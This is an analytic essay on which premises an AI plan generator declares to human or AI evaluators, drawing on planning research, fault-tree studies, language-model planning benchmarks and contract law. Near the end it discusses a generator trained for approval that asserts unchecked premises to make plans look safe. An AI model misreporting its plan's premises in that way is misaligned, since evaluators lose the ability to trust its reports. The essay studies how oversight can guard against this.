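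Dewar and colleagues use "important" in an unusual sense, to describe an assumption whose failure would change the plans. They didn't count "the Army will fight alongside other nations" as important, even though the Army put a lot of money and effort into fighting alongside allies, because its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone on some occasion. They did count "our long-range weapons will be effective", because the Army's whole concept of operations relied on it.

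Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing" and gives the example of a dinner for two at a restaurant. The plan can't succeed unless the other person is free that evening. This assumption is very vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The same assumption can therefore be worth declaring in one plan but not in another.

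The period a plan covers also matters. Dewar and colleagues remark that without a time limit every assumption is vulnerable. If a disk has a 2% chance of failing in a year, its chance of failing tonight is about 1 in 18,000. A five-year plan for the company's servers should probably mention disk failure, but the overnight plan probably doesn't need to.

For the Army, Dewar and colleagues read the planning documents, interviewed the people who had written them, and agreed on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these openly and left the other eight implicit. Of the nine they print as examples, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important. This counts against a rule that simply asks planners to write down their assumptions, because here the planners had written down the less useful ones.

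Once the planners find an assumption that is load-bearing and vulnerable, they prepare three things. A signpost is an event that clearly shows the assumption getting weaker or stronger. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true (or, occasionally, to make it false), and a hedging action prepares for its failure. For "nobody writes to the old database after 01:00", the signpost could be a write appearing in the server's records, the shaping action locking the database, and the hedging action keeping the old copy for a week.

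If the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking the assumptions by risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. This corresponds to L × p and leaves out d and c. The disk space premise might stay on the list under this ranking, because the plan depends on it and it could well be false. The method suits planners who have months to prepare for each failure, but for an evaluator with one afternoon, it also matters whether reading about the premise will change anything.

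They thought a list of 2,000 assumptions was clearly too long, but warned against dropping any early, because the Soviet threat in Europe had just disappeared, an event that once looked unlikely enough to leave out. They also wanted the organisation's leaders to approve any cuts, because planners who drop an assumption have made a choice on the leaders' behalf. Similarly, a plan generator that leaves out a premise has accepted a risk on the company's behalf.

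### From Glasgow to Moscow

In *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles*, McCarthy (2001) divides a plan's premises into stated and unstated ones, using an example about air travel. A traveller wants to get from Glasgow to Moscow by way of London. Flying from x to y has three stated preconditions: the traveller is at x, the traveller has a ticket, and there is a flight from x to y. Using circumscription, a program can conclude that flying to London and then to Moscow will get the traveller there.

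McCarthy then adds the fact that the traveller loses the ticket in London. The program can no longer draw that conclusion, but it can show that a longer plan works: fly to London, buy a ticket, fly to Moscow. None of the earlier facts has to change. Stating the ticket as a premise also lets the program search for an action that restores it when it fails. If the program had only the information that "something is wrong", it would have no specific premise to restore.

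The traveller must also be clothed and be able to walk and speak English. McCarthy admits that these conditions resemble the ticket in one respect, but thinks it unreasonable to mention them in a description of air travel. He gives no rule for deciding which conditions to mention, but the declaration test suggests one. People lose and forget tickets, and a reminder before they leave home can save the trip. Nobody needs a reminder to get dressed, because a traveller who forgot would notice before reaching the airport, so d is close to zero.

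Under this test, the premises worth declaring can also vary with the traveller. For a traveller who uses a wheelchair, "the passenger can walk to the gate" is false, and the airline needs to know. McCarthy saw that this case was awkward for his method. He considered covering all the unstated conditions with one abnormality predicate, like the one for Robbie's gripper. But a traveller who can't walk remains abnormal even after someone has brought a wheelchair, so the default fails and the program can no longer assume the conditions about clothes and English either. He suggested that the predicate could keep track of individual exceptions and check that somebody had dealt with each one, but he didn't develop the idea. He called the article tentative because he had heard that its formal system contained a mistake.

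His description also gives buying a ticket no preconditions, so the traveller in London always has enough money and there is always a seat.

### Weighing a model's own assumptions

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar calculation inside an AI agent. In its experiment, pairs of simulated agents share household chores, such as finding a pudding, some juice, an apple and two cupcakes and putting them on a coffee table. An agent can't see into other rooms or closed cupboards. It can message its partner, but that takes time it could spend searching.

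Their method, the Planner-Composer-Evaluator, has three parts, all of which use a language model:

1. The planner reasons in words about the available actions and suggests one. Its reasoning contains assumptions that it doesn't compare with one another, such as that the bathroom cabinet might hold something useful.
2. The composer picks out these assumptions and arranges them in a tree, with one branch for each assumption being true and another for it being false. It starts with those that are most uncertain and have the most influence on what to do, and adds new ones where the reasoning supplies too few. It stops after three levels, or earlier if another assumption wouldn't change the action. Each path through the tree ends in an action.
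3. The evaluator scores every path, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

The score is:

likelihood × gain − λ × cost

Likelihood is the model's estimate of the chance that the assumptions on the path are true. Gain is its estimate of how much the action would then advance the goal. Cost depends on the distance to walk or the length of the message, and λ sets the weight of cost.

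In one case, an agent called Alice needs only a loaf of bread. The planner suggests going back to the bedroom, which she has already searched. The composer lists two assumptions, that the bread is in the bedroom and that it is in the kitchen. The evaluator gives the first a very low likelihood because Alice's records show her earlier search, so she goes to the kitchen.

Seo and colleagues compared their method with four others on two sets of simulated tasks. For the first set of ten tasks, they counted the steps needed to finish. For the second set of 24, they measured the share of target objects that the agents delivered in time.

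| Language model | Steps, new method | Steps, best other method | Delivered, new method | Delivered, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

The new method did best with every model, but it didn't always use the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). On the delivery tasks with GPT-4o mini, it used about 198,000 tokens, compared with 113,000 for the method that used the fewest, which delivered only 62.5% of the objects.

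The comparisons with parts of the method removed matter more for declarations. On the first set of tasks, GPT-4o mini needed 46.7 steps with the planner alone, 47.3 with only the composer added, and 46.8 with only the evaluator added. With only ten tasks, such small differences mean little. But setting out the assumptions without scoring them doesn't seem to have helped, whereas doing both cut the steps by about 8% and used 66% more tokens.

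The result also depended on making λ, the weight on cost, large enough. When Seo and colleagues halved it, the agent needed 58.7 steps, many more than with the planner alone. In a separate trial with twelve human partners, an agent that had to send a message before every physical action took 114 steps on average, compared with 72 for one that chose when to speak. Several participants complained that the messages interrupted them, and an evaluator who has to answer a question about every premise might feel the same.

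All three models are small and much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The method kept its advantage with versions of Gemma up to 27 billion parameters, and when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. But a much stronger model might weigh its assumptions well enough without a separate tree. The study also didn't test declarations, because the same agent made, scored and acted on the assumptions, and nobody else had to understand them.

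### Declarations that don't help

The assumption "The network will perform adequately" can't be shown to be false, because its author can decide afterwards what counted as adequate. A more useful assumption is "The link between the servers will carry at least 100 megabits a second all night", which could be false and which the evaluator can compare with last week's measurements.

Ordinary nouns can also be vague. In Jackson's example of an airline system, everybody talks about flights, but it can be unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, or whether one flight can have two legs flown by different planes. He recommends building descriptions from a few terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, just as "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin". The word "write" in the database plan needs the same care. An administrator may believe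 that there will be no writes after 01:00 and still intend to correct an address by hand at 01:30. Wording the premise as "No person or program will change any record after 01:00" would remind him of that correction.

A premise can be precise and still be no help to the evaluator in judging the plan. Nearly every plan that involves a computer assumes that the electricity will stay on, and the evaluator already takes this for granted. When Dewar and colleagues searched plans for assumptions, they found that statements reflecting a choice were more revealing than statements of quality. Every army wants good soldiers, but an army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about its enemies. The plan generator can ask whether another sensible plan for the same job would do without the premise. Last night's backup is worth mentioning because this plan deletes the old copy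 straight away, and a plan that kept the old copy for a month would depend much less on the backup. The electricity is worth mentioning only if something about tonight is unusual, such as electricians working in the building.

Some premises are useful only to readers who can check them. A manager can only accept the premise "the comparison program treats accented letters the same way on both servers", but a database administrator could test it on ten records in a few minutes. The plan generator should send this premise to the administrator, or give the manager the result of a test. If nobody could check a premise, as with "the disk controller has no unknown faults", stating it gives no one anything to do, so the risk belongs in the residual.

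### Estimates from the source that missed the obstacle

One objection to the test is that a plan generator that failed to identify the danger of the billing program is unlikely to estimate p well. It may put p far too low, or it may miss the premise and make no estimate at all.

If the AI has thought of the premise, it only needs to judge whether p is above c / (d × L). For the backup, this threshold is 2 / (0.9 × 400), or about 1 in 180, so the decision is the same whether p is 2% or 10%. A mistake near the threshold matters little, because stating the premise is then worth about as much as leaving it out.

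Seriously underestimating p can lose many hours when L is large. If the plan generator puts the chance of a bad backup at 0.1% when it is really 2%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.36 hours, less than the 2 hours that including the premise would take, and leaves the premise out. On average, the company loses 5.2 hours as a result. For premises with a large L, it is safer to use the highest p that anyone involved would defend.

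The plan generator also doesn't have to supply all the figures itself. The company may have records of how often its backups failed to restore, the evaluator knows how long a check takes, and the people who use the data know how much harm losing it would do. Using their figures also helps if the plan generator has some incentive to make its plan look safe.

Dewar and colleagues asked people who hadn't written the Army's plan what might undermine it. They told 16 experts at RAND to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each expert had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant to the Army, without requiring them to predict those changes. One question was whether the United Nations had acquired enough military force to impose its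 decisions. If it had, that would undermine the assumption that the US Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. Fourteen experts finished all three rounds of the exercise. Because they all worked at RAND, they may have shared some blind spots.

In the household experiment, human experts accepted 80.6% of the assumptions that the composer had extracted or added, and judged the rest wrong or unsupported. The experts and the evaluator also scored the same paths from 1 to 5, and their scores differed on average by 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. Seo and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems generous. If the experts had used all five scores equally often, someone who answered 3 every time would have been only 1.2 points out on average. But the evaluator did give paths with an invalid assumption a lower final score, averaging 2.51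 compared with 3.63 for the rest, so a model can apparently discount some of its own mistakes even when its estimates are rough.

The test only sorts premises that somebody has written down, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can't know when they have found every important assumption. Dewar's book recommends showing the list to someone with a different background, under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". The wording encourages the reader to add something that seems obvious, and Dewar reports that planners have found some of their most critical assumptions this way. A database administrator who reads five premises under that heading may well ask why billing isn't among them, but if there were two hundred, she would probably assume it was included.

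## How well people and language models find missing preconditions

Psychologists have tested how readily people notice what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Their tree was for a car that won't start, and they removed whole branches to see whether people would allow for the missing ones.

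### A fault tree with branches missing

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which three groups of college students saw different versions of a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". One group saw the full tree. Another saw it without starting, ignition and mischief, and the last group saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Every student imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

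The students who saw the whole tree put 39% of the delays under starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", the only place left for such delays, but they put only roughly 16% there, about twice 7.8%. They assigned most of the difference to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which they could see.

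The instructions had told the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and that "all other problems" was included for this reason. A plan that ends with "other things may also go wrong" gives its evaluator much the same warning, and the students' answers suggest that the warning will have little effect.

The experiment shows that the students' answers depended heavily on which branches the diagram included, although they were all judging the same cars. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody compared the estimates with records of real breakdowns. The 46.8% is what other students believed, and they may have given mischief too large a share because it was printed in front of them.

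The students were dividing up failures that had already happened, but an evaluator wants to know how likely a failure is. Slovic and colleagues also report a second study, which replicated the result and asked how likely a car was to fail to start, from any cause. People who saw a pruned tree thought failure less likely than people who saw the full one. A plan that lists few obstacles may therefore look safer than the same plan with more obstacles listed.

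Suppose a car fails to start on 5% of mornings, and its owner fixes everything on the tree that lacks the starting, ignition and mischief branches. If he thinks "all other problems" cause 16% of failures, he will expect the car to fail on 0.8% of mornings from now on. If the students with the full tree were right, it will fail on about 2.3%. An evaluator who checks every item on a list may likewise conclude that little risk is left.

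Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. They were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. In a later experiment, described in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully allow for what the tree omitted. It makes sense to send the database plan to an administrator instead of a manager, but the administrator may also miss things.

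### Forgetting, sorting and trusting

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the students' mistake, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who doesn't see "ignition" on the page may never think of the ignition and so fail to account for it.

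If ambiguity is the explanation, the student does think of the missing cause but assigns it to one of the remaining branches. For example, a worn starter motor is an electrical fault, so someone could reasonably count it as a battery problem. Part of the apparent bias would then come from vague labels rather than forgetting.

Credibility is the reader's trust in whoever drew the tree. Readers may assume that an expert would have given every important cause its own branch, so anything left under "all other problems" must be minor. McCarthy described a similar convention for puzzles, that the text leaves out nothing relevant. This assumption is sensible for a good repair manual but risky for a plan whose author may have overlooked something.

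To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and separately examined which causes people came up with on their own.

Each explanation could be partly right, and each calls for a different precaution. If evaluators forget what they can't see, they should write down their own list of obstacles before reading the plan generator's. If they put causes in the wrong category, the plan needs clearer categories. If they trust the author too much, it would help to tell them how the list was made, for example that a model produced it in one attempt and nobody who runs the server has read it.

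### The obstacles that come to mind

An evaluator who makes her own list will still think of some obstacles more easily than others. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. They usually knew which causes were most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

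The causes of death that people overestimated were mostly dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and attract little notice. If the same is true of the ways a plan can fail, an evaluator will think of a ransomware attack before an expired password.

Recent experience has a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains saw no need to worry about floods larger than the ones they remembered. In the same way, a company whose last database move failed because of the network may focus on testing the network before the next move and overlook other possible causes of failure.

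Mentioning a remote danger can also make it seem more likely. Researchers working on recombinant DNA raised the hypothetical risk that new organisms might escape, but soon regretted it because the public forgot how hypothetical the risk was. Similarly, mentioning a meteorite in the plan would waste five seconds of the evaluator's time. Worse, it might distract her from the backup.

People are also much too sure of the judgments they reach this way. In one experiment, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. In another experiment, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and how to express doubt. They still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on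 about a third of the questions, and 17% of those answers were wrong.

Slovic and colleagues think an important reason people are overconfident is that they don't realise their knowledge rests on assumptions, many of them shaky. For example, 30% of participants in the first experiment wrongly gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. They may have assumed, without noticing, that the cause of death they could recall more easily was more common. Even an honest planner can't declare an assumption he doesn't know he is making.

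Experts did no better in some of the cases that Slovic and colleagues collected. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the serious problems they met during construction. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. The 1 in 300 rate would have been a better starting point than their confidence, because it included dams that failed for reasons nobody had foreseen.

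### Three abilities to test in a language model

A language model can suggest fifty obstacles to a database move in under a minute, so it could help with the ones people forget. Whether it makes plans safer depends on how well it names obstacles when asked, notices that a needed fact is missing, and keeps to preconditions already stated. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

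People can fairly easily check whether the obstacles a model names are real. In the household study of the Planner-Composer-Evaluator, human experts accepted about four-fifths of the assumptions the model stated. That figure doesn't show how many important assumptions the model missed. To measure omissions, a researcher needs a list of what the model should have found, and no such list is complete for a real-world action.

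One way around this is to start from plans that are known to have failed. The researcher gives the model the original plan, withholds the cause of the failure, and asks what could go wrong. The question should be "What could interfere with the copy?" rather than "Could a billing program interfere with the copy?" The second question is easy, but whoever asks it has already found the obstacle.

Fischhoff and colleagues' design would also work on a language model. A researcher would give the model the same plan several times, sometimes with the full list of obstacles and sometimes with a shortened one, and ask each time how likely the plan is to fail for an unlisted reason. If the answer hardly changes, the model has the same bias as the students.

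A different test shows whether a model notices a missing fact. A researcher takes a solvable problem, deletes one fact that the solution needs, and sees whether the model asks for it. For example, suppose somebody tells the plan generator to move the customer database, but the company has two, one for each country it sells in. The generator should ask which one to move, but it could easily pick the larger one and write a flawless plan for moving it.

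*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a simpler version of this problem, in which a model should decline to answer a question that can't be answered. Models were still weak at it, and some work found that training them to reason made them worse. Even a model that did well might not help the company much, since it could decline without working out which fact it lacked.

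### Planning with the preconditions in plain view

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether models keep to stated preconditions. They used 50 tasks written in PDDL, a formal language that gives each action preconditions and effects, much like Ginsberg and Smith's household operator. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls with two grippers, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, assigning traffic to servers, and finding beds for hospital patients. A program checked every action against the formal version of the task.

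GPT-5 translated the tasks into English, and the researchers compared the translations with the originals by hand. The models got this English version, which included what each action required, such as that a server must have spare capacity before it can take on more traffic.

Forty of the tasks had a solution and ten didn't. In the offline tests, a model read the description and had to return a complete plan or report that none existed. In the online tests, it worked one step at a time, with one tool for acting and others for looking things up, including the current state of the task and the requirements of each action. If it tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The instructions warned the model about this and advised it to check the state when unsure.

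The researchers tried four models with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Offline, simple request | Offline, best prompting method | Online, best agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
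| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o got its best result when prompted to think step by step before writing the plan. But there were only 40 tasks, and none of the differences between prompting methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks included an action whose preconditions weren't met at that point. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Far fewer plans met every precondition but missed the goal.

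Every model did worse online, which is odd, because an online agent can do everything an offline one can. It can read the whole task, work out a complete plan and then carry it out within the limit on tool calls. The agents averaged 5.8 actions and only 0.5 checks of the current state per attempt. Precondition violations ended 84% of their failed attempts on solvable tasks.

Looking more often would have exposed many of these mistakes, but looking too rarely can't explain why the agents did worse than offline planners, which couldn't look at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect the agents did worse because they committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

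These results don't measure whether a model can discover a precondition, because every requirement was in the text offline and the agent could get them all with a single call online. The tasks are also closed models, so an event outside the model, such as a cleaner unplugging the server, could not happen. The study is still relevant to declared assumptions because a declaration protects the company only if the executor acts on it. If a plan included the condition "do not start the copy unless the old database is locked", an executor that behaved like these agents might well start without checking the lock.

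The tasks with no solution come closer to testing whether a model can detect that something is missing. In one of them, the destination city has no truck, so the package can't be delivered. The models correctly identified a task as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those came from a single task in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball. On the solvable tasks, they made one false claim of impossibility in 1,440 attempts, so 32 of their 33 claims of impossibility were correct. An evaluator working with such a model should take a claim of impossibility seriously, but shouldn't assume that a task can be done because the model made no such claim.

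### A reviewer that sees only what the planner sees

One of the agent designs included a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. This resembles Drexler's division between plan generator and evaluator, but the critic didn't help. Precondition violations ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. With the critic, another 15% of attempts ran out of tool calls, compared with 0.6% without it, because every rejected proposal used one up.

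The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state. If the agent wrongly believed that a server had spare capacity, the history might not show the critic the mistake. An AI evaluator that read only the database plan would have the same problem. To judge whether "last night's backup restores" is true, it would need access to the backup or to somebody who has tested it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a program check formally written preconditions and block any action whose preconditions don't hold. They cite earlier work in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while a reliable external checker improved them. They don't know whether their agents would have recovered after being blocked. Such a program would stop the executor from copying an unlocked database, but it wouldn't detect an obstacle that nobody had described.

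All four models are several generations behind the strongest systems of October 2026, and the OpenAI versions date from the summer of 2024. The study also left out models trained to reason at length, because the prompting methods it tested were designed for models without that training. Earlier studies it cites found that reasoning models planned much better but were still unreliable on large problems or when the names of actions and objects were disguised. One of the first reasoning models, o1-preview, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

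The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Averaged over prompting methods, offline success ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 61% for the strongest, while the averages for the six methods ranged from 28% to 48%. A current model might score much higher on the same tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The study's test method is still useful because it checks each action and includes impossible tasks.

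### Does learned common sense remove the problem?

McCarthy tried to write down what everybody knows about boats. A language model has learned a great deal of this from text, without anyone writing rules. One could conclude that the qualification problem came from programming common sense by hand, and that it disappears once machines learn it instead.

This is right about a large part of the problem. Ginsberg and Smith's household program had no way to express that a child had glued the television to its shelf, but a model that works in English can describe this and explain why the television won't move. It also doesn't need a separate rule for every exception. A capable model can work out what will happen when it is told that a rod connects two blocks and that a third block is in the way.

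Thielscher wanted a program that would ignore potatoes in tailpipes until something made them relevant, but left its design to others. Language models come close to this. A model asked how to start a car is unlikely to mention potatoes, but it can consider them if told that children have been pushing vegetables into exhaust pipes. A model that finds an unfamiliar code in the disk controller's log may treat it as a reason for doubt, even though no programmer has written a rule for it.

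Learned common sense helps much less with checking. A model can't learn from general reading that this company runs its billing program at 3 a.m. It can look at the schedule or ask an administrator, if it has access and thinks to do so, but the schedule won't show a correction to an address that an administrator decides to make at midnight.

The argument that no practical list is complete also holds for models, because it doesn't depend on how much the author of the list knows. Suppose somebody had trained a model on everything written before 1896, the year Becquerel found that uranium salts had darkened photographic plates in a closed drawer. The model could have listed the known ways to spoil a plate more thoroughly than any photographer, but its training data wouldn't have described radiation from uranium. It might have added "or some unknown influence", but nobody could have checked for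 that. A model with better common sense can leave out fewer preconditions, but it can't show that it has left out none.

A model's common sense may also have some of the same gaps as ours. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often each cause of death occurred closely followed the coverage. Language models learn from what people choose to write about, so they may also name dramatic obstacles more readily than dull ones. If so, an evaluator and a model could agree on a list of preconditions that leaves out a dull one, such as that the password hasn't expired.

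A language model's defaults are also harder to inspect than those of the older logical systems. Anyone could read Robbie the robot's rules to see which obstacles he could consider, but nobody can read a language model's defaults off its parameters in this way. If its plan doesn't mention the billing program, the evaluator can't tell whether the model considered billing and dismissed it or never considered it. She can ask, and the model will generate a reason, but as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, a model's explanation need not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

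The claim also depends on the assumption that a model will act on a precondition it knows. The agents in the planning tests could look up that a server needs spare capacity, but they often attempted impossible actions anyway. Newer models may do this less, but a company would have to measure it separately from how much the model knows.

For the database move, the evaluator could ask a model what commonly goes wrong with overnight copies and ask the administrator what is unusual about this server. The model would probably suggest checking for scheduled jobs, and the administrator would know that one runs at 3 a.m.

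## What should happen to the premises a plan leaves unstated

Suppose the plan generator declares the few premises most worth the evaluator's time. Hundreds remain unstated, and one of them is that no other system still reads the old copy of the database. Step 3 switches over the staff and programs the generator knows about. But a program in the company's warehouse prints address labels on the first of each month, using addresses it reads straight from the old server. If nobody remembers this program, step 4 deletes the data it needs.

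### Five treatments of one premise

The generator can assume the premise is true without mentioning it, which adds no text to write or read. But readers then can't tell that the plan depends on it. The warehouse manager could have corrected the mistake in a minute, but nothing prompted her to. When the labels fail to print three weeks later, somebody also has to work out that the database move was the cause.

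Alternatively, the company can publish defaults that every plan relies on unless it states otherwise, such as "after a move, nothing reads the old copy". The manager can then object once, to the list, instead of reading every plan. Somebody has to update the list, and everyone has to know what is on it. This usually goes wrong when a default suits most cases but not the current one, and people no longer read the list closely enough to notice.

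The generator can also treat the premise as unknown and ask the administrator. That takes him fifteen minutes, or delays the move by a night if he has already gone home, and he may not know about the warehouse program either. Asking too often makes the answers worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

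A stricter executor would refuse to delete the old copy until somebody establishes that nothing reads it, but nobody can prove this conclusively. The company could watch the old server for 30 nights, which would reveal the label program but might miss one that runs once a year for the tax return. When refusal goes wrong, it usually delays work that was safe, and people who tire of the delays may bypass the executor.

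Finally, the generator can cover the premise by stating a residual risk, such as "There is a 4% chance that something we haven't found still reads the old copy." Somebody has to estimate that figure, preferably from earlier moves. If it is a guess, the evaluator may trust it too much.

The table compares the five treatments using invented figures. There is a 4% chance that some other system reads the old copy, in which case deleting it takes up 50 hours of staff time. Each night's delay takes up three hours. The administrator knows about the other system 70% of the time, a published default leads somebody to object half the time, and 30 quiet nights reduce the 4% chance to 1%.

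| Treatment | Work and delay | Average loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it silently | none | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Rely on a published default | almost none for one plan | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Ask the administrator | 15 minutes | 0.6 hours | 0.85 hours |
| Refuse until 30 nights pass without a read | 90 hours | 0.5 hours | 90.5 hours |
| State a 4% residual | almost none | 2 hours | 2 hours |

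Asking is the best option here, but only because the administrator is well informed. If he knew about the other system only 10% of the time, asking would lose an average of 2.05 hours, slightly more than saying nothing.

Stating the residual is no better than saying nothing unless the evaluator acts on it. She might see the 4% and keep the old copy for a month. Suppose the extra storage is equivalent to losing half an hour, and connecting the label program to the new server takes two hours once somebody notices that it is still using the old one. The average loss is then 0.5 + (0.04 × 2) = 0.58 hours, less than for any treatment in the table. She still doesn't know whether the premise is true, but she loses much less time if it is false.

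No company can ask about every premise or publish every default. A premise nobody has thought of will go unstated under any policy, so a company can only choose how to handle the premises someone has noticed.

### How contract law fills gaps

Courts faced this choice long before programmers did. A contract can't provide for everything, and when the parties disagree about something it omits, a court may have to supply the missing term. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) examines how the law should choose that term.

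The usual answer in contract law was to fill a gap with whatever most parties would have wanted, which saves most people from having to write it down. In American commercial law, for example, if a contract for the sale of goods omits the price, the court can supply a reasonable one.

But if the contract omits the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it, which amounts to filling the gap with a quantity of zero. Neither party would want that. Ayres and Gertner called a default term like this a penalty default, and explained it by its effect on people who are still writing their contract. The parties can state the quantity far more easily than a court could work it out later, and the risk of an unenforceable contract makes them do so.

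A penalty default can also give one party a reason to share information with the other. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because a carrier wouldn't ordinarily expect a late delivery to stop a mill. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. The carrier can then take more care and charge for it.

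Ayres and Gertner saw that the informed party might still keep quiet. A miller who reveals that his shipment is unusually important may have to pay more, so he may prefer to accept the risk.

If a plan doesn't say whether anything else reads the old copy of the database, a rule based on what is usually true would assume that nothing does. Under a penalty default, the executor would have to assume that something still does, and could not delete the copy unless the plan explicitly denied this and gave evidence. The generator then couldn't get step 4 approved by leaving the premise out. A penalty default suits premises that the generator can investigate more easily than the evaluator can, and whose failure would do lasting damage. Applying one to the electricity supply would only add a line to every plan.

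*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the theory of contracts to the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Contracts leave things out, and so do reward functions, the numerical scores that AI systems learn to maximise. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room but forgets to mention a vase in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A human employee would walk round it, although no employment contract mentions vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. The paper proposes research into AI systems that could use the same norms to fill the gaps in their instructions.

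This would help most with premises about permission and meaning. A system that understood workplace norms would avoid destroying data that colleagues are using, but it would still have to check whether the warehouse is using this data.

The parallel with contracts also fails because a miller who leaves something unsaid can lose money by it, while a plan generator loses nothing when the labels fail to print. The company bears that loss under either default, so neither default can shift it to the generator that left the premise unstated.

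Rejecting the plan may still work as a penalty if developers have trained the generator to get its plans approved. But that training also encourages it to write "nothing else reads the old copy" without checking, since it faces no consequences if the sentence is false, whereas a miller who lied to the carrier might have to answer for it in court. The rule for plans therefore has to require evidence the evaluator can verify, such as a month of access records from the old server. The company could also make the generator's supplier pay for certain undeclared premises, which would give the supplier a reason to improve the generator.

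### Approved under one set of defaults, run under another

A single court decides how to fill a gap in a contract, but the database plan's generator, evaluator and executor may each fill a gap in the plan differently.

Step 4 is to delete the old copy. Suppose the generator takes "delete" to mean moving the data to a holding area, where it can be recovered for 30 days. The evaluator assumes the same and approves the plan, accepting the risk of a two-hour repair. But the executor's tool erases data immediately, so the company is risking a 50-hour loss even though all three agree on the wording of the step.

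Step 2 has a similar gap, because it has no instruction for what to do if the two copies differ. The generator may assume that the executor will stop. But an executor that by default finishes every step and reports problems at the end would delete the old copy and then report that the new one lacks forty records.

A single agent that both wrote and ran the plan would be less likely to misinterpret it. The company can get part of this benefit by using the same model in all three roles, but the evaluator is then more likely to share the generator's factual errors. It seems better for the three to share their conventions (what "delete" means, when to stop) while the evaluator remains free to question the generator's factual assumptions. The evaluator needs to be told that the generator assumes nothing reads the old copy, but doesn't have to accept that assumption.

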